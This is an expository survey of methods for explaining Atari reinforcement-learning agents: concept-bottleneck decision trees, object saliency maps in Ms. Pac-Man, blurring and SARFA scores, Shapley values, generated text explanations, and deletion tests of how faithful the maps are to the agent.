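*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces agents called SCoBots that work in three steps. First, a program lists the objects and their properties, such as type, position and size. Fixed formulas then turn the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. Finally, a decision tree picks the action from these relations. Because trees are hard to train by trial and error, the researchers first trained a small neural network on the relations and then fitted a tree to its decisions. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because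 the skier is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag.

After people removed irrelevant properties and, in some games, added rewards, SCoBots scored higher than a pixel-based PPO agent in seven of nine games. In Kangaroo, they averaged 4,050 points to the pixel agent's 790. But the pixel agents were weak baselines in some of these games. PPO scored 13,297 in Kangaroo under an older emulator set-up, in which the game did not randomly repeat the agent's last action and the researchers clipped the rewards.

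The trees also revealed a flaw in how the agents played Pong. One tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely (their heights have a correlation of 0.996). When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both SCoBots and pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the pixel-based agents had not exposed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which could play with or without a visible opponent.

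This shortcut explains the Pong results in the table above, where the scores of the agents with a property list dropped from 21 to −21 once the opponent stopped moving after its shot. Named objects did not prevent the shortcut, but a person could find and remove it in a readable policy.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested robustness more broadly. They altered 17 Atari games, mostly in ways that should make them easier, and ran trained agents on the new versions. SCoBots lost the least, about 20% of their score overall. They also tested about 130 people on 15 of the games, and the people's scores rose in 13. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. The object-based agents coped with new colours but still lost heavily in most games with changed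 rules.

The original SCoBots experiment covered nine games but not Ms. Pac-Man, which is set in a maze. A distance in pixels does not show whether a wall is in the way. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues name mazes as a limit of their method and suggest adding a path-finding program. Broad descriptions can also hide differences that matter for the next move. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Kangaroo, where "left of the ladder" covers a huge number of different screens. To help with such ambiguous states, the paper's agent asks a human expert for advice when it is most uncertain.

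Another obstacle is that decision trees extracted from neural agents often remain too large for people to understand reliably, as Ringer and Tokic (2026) point out in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. Rules that choose every joystick move have the same problem. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. NUDGE, an earlier rule-based agent for this game, needs 16 rules and an average of about 24 checks for each move.

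Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, 2026) reduced this to between two and four rules and at most three checks on average. Their rules choose between skills instead of joystick moves. One version for Seaquest surfaces if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and otherwise fights. A language model drafted the rules and the reward for each skill from the game's manual, and a person checked them. The resulting agents outscored the neural baselines in Seaquest and rescued more divers. When the researchers removed all the enemies, these agents did even better, while the baselines did worse. A neural network still carries out each skill, so the rules explain why the submarine is surfacing but not why it swerves on the way up. Emunds and colleagues did not test whether people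 understand the rules.

Language models can also write the whole policy as a program. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, had one write and revise Python programs that play Atari games. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the position, size and velocity of each object and asked for a program that turns them into an action. After each game, the model received a record of the play and revised the program. In Pong, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and often arrived too late. The revision aimed for the height the ball would reach five steps later:

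predicted height = current height + 5 × vertical speed

It also cut the program's error tolerance from 8 pixels to 4. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game, and a reader can see what changed.

Across six Atari games, these programs beat PPO agents trained for 20 million steps in three (Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby) and lost to them in the other three (Pong, Breakout and Freeway). Each score is from the best game in a run, which favours a method whose results vary a lot, and 72% of the games scored below the best already reached in the same run. To test robustness, Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The unchanged programs still worked under stronger gravity, added drag or a narrower gap. When gravity pulled upwards, they failed even after the researchers refitted all the numbers, because the program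 would have needed a different structure.

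## Computing an object saliency map

An object saliency map estimates how much each object contributed to a move. To test a ghost, for example, a program paints over it, runs the network on the altered screen and records how much the Q-value of the chosen action changes. Li and colleagues use the same formula as Iyer and colleagues.

An object has no obvious derivative of the kind that pixel saliency uses, because it is a patch of many pixels rather than a single number that a program can adjust slightly. Removing the whole object avoids this problem.

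### From frame to map

For a state s, the program works as follows:

1. Run the network on s. The action with the highest Q-value is a, the one the agent takes. Record Q(s,a).
2. Take an object from the list and mask it, which means painting over its pixels so that it seems to be absent. Call the altered state sₒ.
3. Run the network on sₒ and record the value of the same action a, even if another action now has a higher value.
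4. Compute w = Q(s,a) − Q(sₒ,a).
5. Put the object back and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next one.
6. Shade each object according to its w.

Computing the saliency of k objects takes k + 1 runs of the network, one on the original frame to get Q(s,a) and one with each object removed. Both papers put the number at 2k because they count the run for Q(s,a) once per object, though its result is the same every time. A Ms. Pac-Man frame with 100 dots, four ghosts and a cherry therefore takes 106 runs instead of 210. Each run also produces the Q-values of all the other actions, so the program needs no further runs to compute w for the moves the agent rejected.

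The formula needs Q-values, but an actor-critic agent such as A3C outputs action probabilities and a state value. A researcher could use either in place of Q. The resulting map would show each object's effect on the probability of an action if they used the action probabilities, or on the agent's estimate of future reward if they used the state value.

### Sign and shading

The sign of w is the object's *valence*. Li and colleagues call an object "good" if w is positive, meaning the chosen action is worth less without it, and "bad" if w is negative, meaning the action is worth more without it. Suppose Q(s,a) is 5.0. If masking a pellet lowers it to 4.8, the pellet's w is 0.2. If masking a ghost raises it to 5.9, the ghost's w is −0.9.

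On the printed maps, dark objects support the chosen action and light ones count against it. Sundar's thesis reverses the 2018 paper's formula to w = Q(sₒ,a) − Q(s,a), so supporting objects have a negative w. They still appear dark, possibly because greyscale images usually show low numbers as dark. Anyone who combines the 2018 paper's formula with the thesis's description of the numbers will mistake supporting objects for opposing ones, and vice versa.

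In Frostbite, the player hops across rows of floating ice to build an igloo. Sundar's maps of the game show how to read the shading, and the influences in them fit the game's rules. In one frame, the agent jumps down, and the ice block with the strongest positive influence is in the bottom row. In another, the blocks it has already collected have almost no influence. Once the igloo is complete, the agent heads for it, and none of the blocks has much influence.

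The shading shows relative importance. Unless the program uses one fixed scale for all frames, a black pellet in one frame may have a smaller w than a grey pellet in another.

### Ways to remove an object

Li and colleagues fill the object's outline with the background colour. In a plain corridor, the result looks empty, a scene the agent has seen many times. In River Raid, where the background includes both water and land, the method also needs a rule for choosing the colour.

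Sundar describes a more elaborate method, Telea's inpainting, which fills the hole from its edge inwards. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of the known pixels around it, with more weight on nearby pixels and those that continue a line running into the hole. Inpainting can therefore follow a change of background, but it may also smear a neighbouring wall into the hole. Sundar's thesis describes inpainting in one passage and filling with the background colour in the next, so it is unclear which method produced its maps. On a plain background, the two should give nearly the same picture.

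Neither method can restore what an object was hiding. If a ghost is passing over a dot, masking the ghost removes the dot as well, so the ghost's w includes the value of the dot.

Some masked screens could never occur in play. Ms. Pac-Man cannot eat the middle dot of an untouched row without eating dots on the way, yet masking that dot alone produces a row with only the middle dot missing. The problem is worse for objects the game requires. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) computed saliency maps for chess and left the kings on the board, because a position without a king is illegal. They note that removing the paddle from Pong raises the same difficulty. The network still outputs Q-values for an impossible screen, but nothing in its training ensures that they are sensible.

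The result also depends on how many frames the program changes. The agent receives the last four, and a ghost normally appears in all of them. If the program masks the ghost only in the latest frame, the other three still show where it was and which way it was moving. Atari ghosts sometimes blink, so the network may have learned that a ghost missing from one frame is still nearby. The ghost's w would then be too close to zero. Masking all four frames better represents the ghost's absence, but the program has to find the same ghost in each one, at slightly different positions.

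O-DDQN, the agent with object channels, still receives a ghost's position if the program paints over the ghost's pixels but leaves its 1s in the ghost channel. The effect of masking will then again look too small. Clearing only that ghost's 1s removes it completely and keeps the other ghosts in the channel. This happens automatically if the program runs the object detector again on the masked frame, because the detector no longer finds the ghost. Neither paper says how many frames the researchers masked or whether they cleared the channel, so two people who follow the published formula could produce different maps of the same decision.

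### Maps made by blurring

Greydanus and colleagues avoid the need for a list of objects by blurring one small region of the screen after another. They chose blurring because a patch of constant colour can add edges and colours that were not there before, and the network may respond to those instead of to the missing information. For a region centred on pixel (i,j), the altered frame is

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M,

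where I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a soft round spot, close to 1 at its centre and fading to 0 around it, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The saliency of the region is then

S = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))² for the critic, and S = ½ Σ (u(I) − u(I′))² for the actor.

V is the estimated value of the state, and u is the actor's raw outputs, one per action, before the network turns them into probabilities. The sum runs over all actions. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction and interpolated the rest. Their frames were 80 by 80 pixels, so they computed scores at 256 positions, regardless of the number of objects.

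A blur map can reveal the influence of a ghost that an object detector would have missed, or of a wall that nobody thought to list as an object. But one blurred region can cover several objects, and the map then cannot separate their effects. Squaring the difference also removes its sign. A region whose blurring raises the state's value by 2 gets the same score as one whose blurring lowers it by 2, so a threat and a reward can look the same on the map.

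Blurring also tests something different from masking. Greydanus and colleagues describe it as making the agent less certain about what is at a location, whereas masking removes the object from the screen.

They blur only the current frame. Their agents receive one frame at a time and carry information forward in an internal memory, which the blur does not alter. They found that an approaching ball hardly mattered to a Pong agent, but the map would look the same whether the agent ignored the ball or had already worked out its path from earlier frames.

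### Effect on value and effect on choice

An invented example shows what w does and does not measure. Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction where she can go left or go down towards a row of pellets, which the program treats as one object. A cherry is moving through the maze, and she is about equally likely to reach it whichever way she goes.

| Screen | Q(down) | Q(left) | Lead of down over left | Agent's choice | w for down |
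|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.6 | 12.0 | 0.6 | Down | |
| Pellets masked | 11.4 | 11.9 | −0.5 | Left | 1.2 |
| Cherry masked | 11.0 | 10.4 | 0.6 | Down | 1.6 |

The map shades the cherry darkest because it has the higher w. But if the cherry is removed, the agent still goes down, and down leads left by exactly the same margin. If the pellets are removed, the agent goes left. A viewer who assumes that the darkest object explains the move would wrongly conclude that the agent went down because of the cherry rather than the pellets.

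An object can also determine which action the agent chooses but not appear on the map. Suppose that Ms. Pac-Man can also go up, but a ghost there lowers Q(up) to 10.0. Masking the ghost raises Q(up) to 13.0 and leaves the other two values unchanged, so the agent would go up instead of down. The ghost is therefore the reason the agent didn't go up, but its w is 0 because Q(down) is 12.6 with or without it.

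The valence can mislead in a similar way. When Ms. Pac-Man turns right to escape a ghost, the ghost usually lowers the value of every move, including turning right. Its w for that move is then negative, so on the map the ghost appears to count against the move it caused.

One of Sundar's maps shows the effect in a real agent. The agent goes left, and the pellets in that direction are dark, but so is a row of pellets below and to the right. Sundar reads this row as supporting the move to the left. Pellets on the right seem unlikely to favour going left over going right, but they can still raise the Q-value of going left, because it includes rewards the agent could collect later, after turning back.

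The score w therefore measures an object's effect on the estimated value of the chosen action, not its effect on the choice. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes of that behaviour, and of predictions of those outcomes. A Q-value is such a prediction, so w provides the third kind of explanation. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), warns that explanations of this kind do not explain performance either, because an agent that cannot see a feature may act differently and so earn a different return.

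To measure an object's effect on outcomes, researchers have to let the agent act with the object hidden. *VLA-Trace* (2026) did this with networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Painting over the target object with background cut the average success of two networks, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, by 76 and 60 points. A third, OpenVLA, lost more when the researchers hid the robot (69 points) than when they hid the target (48).

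### Comparing actions

The simplest way to measure an object's effect on the choice is to subtract w for an alternative action from w for the chosen action. Masking the pellets lowers the value of down by 1.2 and the value of left by only 0.1, so the pellets contribute 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the lead of down over left. The choice flips because this is more than the lead of 0.6. The cherry contributes 1.6 − 1.6 = 0.

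Puri and colleagues build this kind of comparison into a score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). They criticise Iyer and colleagues' formula for ignoring whether an object affects only the chosen action or all actions alike. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move by about the same amount, so a score based on Q(s,a) alone marks it as important.

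SARFA first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. The *specificity* of an object is the drop in the chosen action's share when the object disappears:

Δp = P(s,a) − P(sₒ,a).

If masking lowers all Q-values equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

The *relevance* of an object depends on the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action and computes the shares of the rest among themselves, with and without the object. It measures the difference between these two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they move apart. It then computes

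K = 1 / (1 + D),

which falls from 1 towards 0 as the object's removal reshuffles the other actions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. If there are only two actions, SARFA leaves out the chosen one and one remains. That action's share is always 1, so D is 0 and K is 1.

In the example, the share of the action "down" is 0.65 on the unchanged screen and 0.38 without the pellets, so Δp = 0.27 and S = 2 × 0.27 / 1.27 = 0.42. The table also includes the ghost from the version with three actions.

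| Masked object | w | Δp | K | SARFA score | Does the choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets below | 1.2 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Cherry | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Ghost above | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.36 | Yes |

SARFA gives the cherry a score of zero and highlights the ghost, which w did not. But the relevance term, K, lowers the ghost's score, which would be 0.45 if K were 1. Puri and colleagues included this term to lower the scores of objects that mainly affect moves other than the one being explained, such as a pawn whose removal makes another chess move more attractive. The ghost also affects only another move, going up, but it is the reason the agent rejected that move. Whether the ghost should count depends on whether the viewer wants to know what made going down good or why the agent did not go up.

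SARFA has two further drawbacks for games like Ms. Pac-Man. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and cannot show when removing an object makes the agent favour its choice more strongly, so it loses the valence. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing all the Q-values in the example by 100 would change none of the agent's decisions but would lower the pellets' score from 0.42 to about 0.005. The relevance term would also hardly matter at that scale, because the harmonic mean of a tiny Δp and a much larger K is close to 2Δp. This matters in practice because Li and colleagues divide all rewards by the largest one in the game.

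Puri and colleagues masked whole pieces in chess and Go, and their maps helped chess players solve puzzles. For the Atari games Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, they used the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, so those maps do not score objects.

Another way to focus on the agent's choice is to look for the parts of the screen that are enough to reproduce it. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network, VisionMask, to select the regions that best explain an agent's actions, without human labels or changes to the agent. One test checks whether the agent still takes the original action when given only those regions.

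### When one object can stand in for another

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each feature separately can produce incorrect maps. Suppose two ghosts block the corridor to the left and Ms. Pac-Man turns right. If the program masks either ghost, the other still blocks the way, and the Q-values hardly change. Both ghosts get a score near zero, although together they are the reason for the turn. Comparing actions does not help, because masking only one ghost does not change the comparison either.

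Objects that work only in combination cause the opposite error. A power pellet beside a ghost offers the chance to eat the ghost. Masking either object removes that chance, so each gets full credit for it and the map counts it twice. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that change one input at a time.

The usual remedy is to remove objects in combination and share out the effect using *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the objects to an empty screen one by one and recording how much the output changes as each one arrives. An object's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of arrival:

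φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ].

Here n is the number of objects, and the sum runs over every set C of objects that excludes object i. The term v(C) is the output when only the objects in C are present, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the objects in C come before i.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car at a junction. A road sign shows the direction to the destination (right) and the distance (10 miles). The car turns right if it can see either one, and otherwise picks a direction at random.

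| What the car can see | Probability of turning right |
|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 |
| Distance only | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

Hiding only the direction or only the distance changes nothing, so a method that hides one at a time scores both at 0. With Shapley values, the direction contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, an average of 0.25. The distance also gets 0.25. The two scores add up to the full difference between 0.5 and 1, as Shapley values always do.

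To explain behaviour with Shapley values, Beechey and colleagues use the probability of an action as v. If v is instead the Q-value of going down, the Shapley values measure effects on value rather than on choice, and the cherry in the earlier example can still rank above the pellets.

An object saliency map treats a masked ghost as a ghost that does not exist, whereas Beechey and colleagues treat a missing feature as unknown. They average the agent's action probabilities over all the states it visits in which the known features have the same values. They point out that an agent has no reason to interpret a placeholder value as missing information unless its training included such placeholders. Masking comes closer to showing what the agent would do without the ghost, while averaging comes closer to showing how much the agent relies on knowing where the ghost is.

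The main obstacle to computing exact Shapley values is the number of object combinations. With 20 objects there are 2²⁰, or about a million, whereas an ordinary object saliency map takes 21 runs. With 105 objects the number has 32 digits. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate the agent's action probabilities from partial information and another to output the Shapley values of all features at once. They preferred this to averaging over a random sample of combinations, which would have to be repeated for every state and whenever the agent changes.

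Some recent studies apply Shapley values to inputs other than objects. Beechey and colleagues use numerical state features, such as an agent's coordinates. Qian and colleagues explain Ms. Pac-Man agents by assigning Shapley values to the 16 unnamed features that their decision trees branch on. *IMPACT-VLA* assigns the values to blocks that each cover one kind of input during one phase of a robot's task. It reruns the task for each combination of blocks, so its values reflect the task's outcomes.

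Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, computed Shapley values for the objects in Atari games. Their program splits each frame into connected patches of one colour and records each patch's position and speed. They trained a decision tree to imitate the agent from these records and computed exact Shapley values for the tree. They chose a decision tree because it performs well and people can interpret it. However, the values describe the tree, which does not always match the agent. It predicted 92% of the agent's actions in Breakout, and 86% when the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random.

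Some newer agents process the scene as separate objects and produce a score for each object as they run, without any masking. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives each object two probabilities, one of being relevant to predicting the value and one of being relevant to predicting the policy. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines how much weight the agent's value and policy networks give to each object in simulated navigation tasks. The value network put nearly all its weight on the target that brings the reward, while the policy network also gave some to other objects in the scene. Such weights require no extra computation, but they do not show what the agent would do if an object were gone.

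## Turning the map into sentences

An object saliency map can show that a pellet below Ms. Pac-Man raised the value of going down. The viewer still has to work out that she went down to eat it, and repeat this for every frame. Sundar found the maps hard to analyse this way and wrote a program that describes them in words. Sundar meant the text to help untrained users and to check whether the maps allow a consistent description of the agent's reasons.

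Lewis, Li and Sycara (2020), in *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork*, give a psychological reason for using text. They cite research showing that people prefer teleological explanations, which give an action's purpose. People would rather hear that a robot turned left to avoid a collision than that the turn raised its long-term probability of reaching a goal, though both may be correct. A Q-value is an estimate of long-term reward, so a map built from Q-values is closer to the second explanation.

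This preference can also mislead, because people readily see purposes where there are none. Lewis and colleagues mention Michotte's experiments, in which viewers thought moving geometric shapes were chasing or leading one another.

### Sundar's template

Sundar's program uses two maps. One is the object saliency map for the current frame, and the other is the change in saliency between this frame and the next. For each map, the program works roughly as follows:

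1. Check for walls on the four sides of Ms. Pac-Man and list the moves open to her.
2. Take the objects in a region of 70 pixels around her and assign each to one of eight directions.
3. Add up the saliency of the objects in each direction, and pick the direction with the most support for the agent's action and the one with the most opposition.
4. Find the most strongly supporting object in the first direction and the most strongly opposing object in the second.
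5. Compute the shortest path through the maze to each of these two objects, before and after the move. If the path has become shorter, Ms. Pac-Man is approaching the object.
6. Insert the action, objects and directions into a fixed template.

The program measures path length rather than straight-line distance because a pellet just behind a wall in the maze may be a long way off. Step 3 of the pseudo-code in the thesis appears to contain a mistake, since it treats the highest total as the most supportive even though supporting objects have negative values.

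In one of Sundar's two examples, the open moves are left, right and down, and the agent pushes the joystick to the upper right. According to the text, a pellet above strongly supports this action, and Ms. Pac-Man is moving towards it. A pellet on the left strongly opposes the action, and she is moving away from it. Overall, a pellet to the upper right attracts her.

The template keeps the sign of the saliency score even where it makes little sense in the game. A sentence may therefore give a pellet as a reason against a move, which a human player would hardly do. This makes the sentences clumsy, but they closely reflect the scores.

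However, adding up saliency by direction can hide an important object. Suppose ten dots on the left each raise the value of the chosen action by 0.1 and a ghost among them lowers it by 0.9. The total for the left is +0.1, which counts as mild support. The text will mention the ghost only if the left has the lowest total of any direction.

### Ranked objects and a trained network

Lewis and colleagues built more knowledge of the game into their rules. Their program ranks objects by their importance in the game, with ghosts first, then edible ghosts, cherries, power pellets and dots. It uses only objects in a limited area around Ms. Pac-Man, because people in their user tests mentioned only nearby objects when they explained her moves. It also sorts moves by whether they fit the expectation that she approaches food and avoids ghosts. In a typical sentence, Ms. Pac-Man moves up to eat the dot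 above her.

Many episodes of the agent's play did not match any rule, so Lewis and colleagues trained a neural network on the sentences the rules had produced, hoping it would cope better with new situations and noisy input. The network receives the five previous game images, five maps of Ms. Pac-Man's position and one object saliency map. An encoder extracts features from these images, and a decoder uses an attention mechanism to select the most relevant features and turn them into a sentence.

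Images of the same maze look so alike that the encoder has difficulty distinguishing them. *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) compared four attention mechanisms for this task. An adaptive one performed best, even though another also received the objects' locations.

The trained network can produce sentences for moves that don't fit the rules, but those sentences are the hardest to trust. All its training examples come from moves that did fit, so it can only produce the kinds of reasons it learned from them. Sundar had suggested training such a network and conceded that its reasons might not fully match the actual causes of the agent's actions.

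### Satisfaction without better prediction

Lewis and colleagues tested the rule-based text with 17 paid participants in a laboratory. The participants did the same matching and prediction tasks as in the 2018 experiment, with text replacing some of the material. Their results did not differ significantly from those of the earlier participants, who had seen object saliency maps.

This is weak evidence that text and maps are equally useful. The earlier participants were students tested in a class, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The groups were also small, with 17 and 20 people. If individual scores varied as much as in 2018 (a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points), the comparison would usually miss a difference of less than about 8 points.

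A second test asked people online how satisfied they were with each explanation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Lewis and colleagues kept 150 responses, half for each text generator. In one group, rule-based text scored 5.11 on average and maps scored 4.89 (p = 0.004). In the other, the trained network's text scored 5.08 and maps scored 4.93 (p = 0.047). Both differences are statistically significant but small. People who rated the text also saw the screenshot and the saliency map, so the test compared a map plus a sentence with a map alone.

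People liked the sentences slightly more, but there is no sign that the sentences helped them predict what the agent would do. One likely reason is that the sentences add no information about the agent, since they mention only a few of the objects already on the map. They can help only if people had trouble reading the map and the objects mentioned matter for the next move.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap. In its study, 28 people predicted the behaviour of the language model GPT-4 with and without explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised the share of correct predictions only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Such a gap can be harmful if it leads people to trust a system they cannot predict. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra,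 Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people preferred text to graphics regardless of expertise, but also evidence that text can make them rely too much on AI.

### This agent or a sensible player

The main objection to these generators is that their rules contain a person's idea of how to play Ms. Pac-Man, so a fluent sentence may describe what a sensible player would be doing rather than the agent's actual reasons. That idea can also be wrong about the game. Lewis and colleagues write that eating a cherry makes the ghosts edible, but power pellets do that.

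Sundar replies that the text describes the network's actual decisions, because it draws on the agent's own saliency values. Sundar contrasts this with earlier work by Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, who trained a system on what people said while they played Atari games. Lewis and colleagues call their approach intermediate, since it uses information from inside the agent but expresses it only in terms of purposes that people find relevant.

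The reply is fair about the choice of objects, since a dot with no effect on the Q-value should not appear in the text as a reason. But the saliency values do not contain the purpose, and the words "to eat" come from the rules. Like the map, the sentence also fails to separate an object's effect on the Q-value from its effect on the choice of action. In the earlier junction example, the cherry had the highest score although Ms. Pac-Man would have gone down without it. Since the rules also rank cherries above pellets, the text could easily name the cherry as her reason.

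Limiting the text to nearby objects is also a problem because it reflects how people explain moves, not how agents choose them. Sundar examined a value prediction network, a different kind of agent that plans several steps ahead. Its saliency maps showed that objects far from Ms. Pac-Man also affected its decisions, and a text about only her surroundings would omit them.

A simple test would keep the frame the same but give the generator another agent's saliency map. If the sentence rarely changed, it would mostly reflect the rules. Neither Sundar nor Lewis and colleagues report such a test.

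### Descriptions by language models

Language models write more naturally than a template, but they also bring far more assumptions about sensible behaviour. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these assumptions in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They used a simulated rescue mission in which one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. They wrote the agents' strategies by hand, so they knew the true reason for each move.

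The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain the agents' moves after giving it a sample of the agent's states and actions, a path through a decision tree trained to imitate the agent, or no information about the agent's behaviour. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy. For the first two strategies, each cell is based on 20 explanations, and the researchers chose moves that fitted both strategies.

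| Agent's strategy | Decision path | States and actions | No behaviour given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they turn up | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore all the rooms first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow a fixed route and ignore the victims | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 assumed that the agents were trying to rescue people, even when the agents were walking a fixed route past the victims. This is the error that critics of the Ms. Pac-Man rules worry about. GPT-4 still predicted 65% of the next moves on the fixed route from the sample of states and actions, though it never identified the reason for them.

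The same assumption does less harm when the agent is sensible. Zhang and colleagues also used a version of Pac-Man in which the model received a list of nearby walls and ghosts, the direction of the closest food and whether the ghosts were edible. Another language model compared the explanations with the true reasons. It ranked GPT-4's as the most correct in 40% of cases when GPT-4 knew nothing about the agent's behaviour, and in 32% when GPT-4 had the decision path.

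In a study with 29 people, a language model's explanations based on the decision path improved predictions of the rescue agents' next moves. The odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times as high as with no explanation, with explanations based on states and actions, or with a template that spelled out the decision path. The paper's main text and appendix match the three ratios to different comparisons, but all three are significant. The template contained the same information, so better wording helped here, probably because the language model inferred the agent's overall strategy, which participants did not know beforehand.

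Participants did not significantly prefer the decision-path explanations to those based on states and actions, even though the decision-path explanations helped them much more. Some said in interviews that they liked an explanation as much as another, or more, even though it did not fit the agent's strategy. Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used GPT-4-turbo to summarise an agent's behaviour over 50 episodes instead of explaining single moves. A program first described in words what the agent saw and did in a simple grid world. Six graduate students watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the model's points, counting partial matches as half.

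No student accepted the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which attributes an inner activity to it. But when an agent acted at random, the model described it as unstructured and did not invent a purpose for it. These scores measure agreement with people who watched the agent, who can also be wrong about its reasons.

In a separate study of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better than a video of selected moments for understanding the agent. Participants given text were not significantly better than those given video at picking out the agent that matched a summary. For one of the three agents, a short-sighted one, text made participants significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

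Researchers can also train a language model to explain an agent. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang et al., 2026) does this with a reward designed to reflect human judgements of explanations. People and language models predicted the agent's decisions more accurately from this model's explanations than from those of models trained in other ways.

Terra and colleagues tried three language models for turning data about an agent into text, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes with the rest, so the researchers used a template instead. To test the sentences, they converted them into rules and counted how often the rules chose the same action as the agent. With the best settings, the rules matched about 80% of the agent's actions across three simple control tasks and a simulation of mobile phone antennas. When the sentences labelled every measurement only as high or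 low, the rules matched 41% in the spacecraft-landing task.

The same test would work for Ms. Pac-Man. If, according to the text, she moves up to eat the dot above her, a researcher can count how often the agent moves up when there is a dot above.

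## Checking that the map reflects the agent

A sentence generated from a saliency map cannot be more faithful to the agent than the map is. Researchers test the map by making a change that should have a predictable effect if the map is faithful, such as erasing the pixels it ranks highest or moving an object in the game. They cannot check the map against a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance which objects drive a trained network's output.

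### Erasing and uncovering pixels

Sundar compared object saliency with four other methods using a deletion test borrowed from image classification. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, erasing the top ones first should quickly lower the agent's confidence in its action. The test works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels of a frame by their importance on the map.
2. Erase the 9 by 9 patch around the most important pixel.
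3. Run the network and record its confidence, which is the chosen action's softmax share.
4. Erase the patch around the next pixel in the order, and continue.

The score is the average fall in confidence over all steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ], with k running from 0 to L.

Here f(x₀) is the confidence on the original frame, f(xₖ) is the confidence after k patches, and L is the number of patches. If confidence falls from 0.60 to 0.50, then 0.40, then 0.30, the score is (0 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30)/4 = 0.15. A map that ranks the most important patch last might produce 0.58, 0.55 and 0.30, which gives a score of 0.09.

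Sundar ran the test on a DQN agent and averaged the results over every frame of one episode of Ms. Pac-Man. Object saliency scored highest. A method that searches for the smallest region whose removal changes the output most did about as well for the first few patches. Pixel saliency and a close variant scored below zero at some steps, and Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the network's last convolutional layer, scored lowest.

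One episode is little evidence because its successive frames are nearly identical. The test also suits methods that work by removing parts of the image, because the test removes them too. These methods include object saliency, which ranks objects by what happens when they are removed, and the runner-up in the early steps. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, rejected deletion tests because they are too similar to the way perturbation-based maps are made.

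An object saliency map may beat a pixel map partly because of its outlines. It puts all its importance on objects and none on empty corridor, where erasing a patch changes little, so a map that shaded the objects at random might also beat a pixel map. Sundar's baseline picked random pixels rather than random objects, so it cannot separate the benefit of the shading from that of the outlines.

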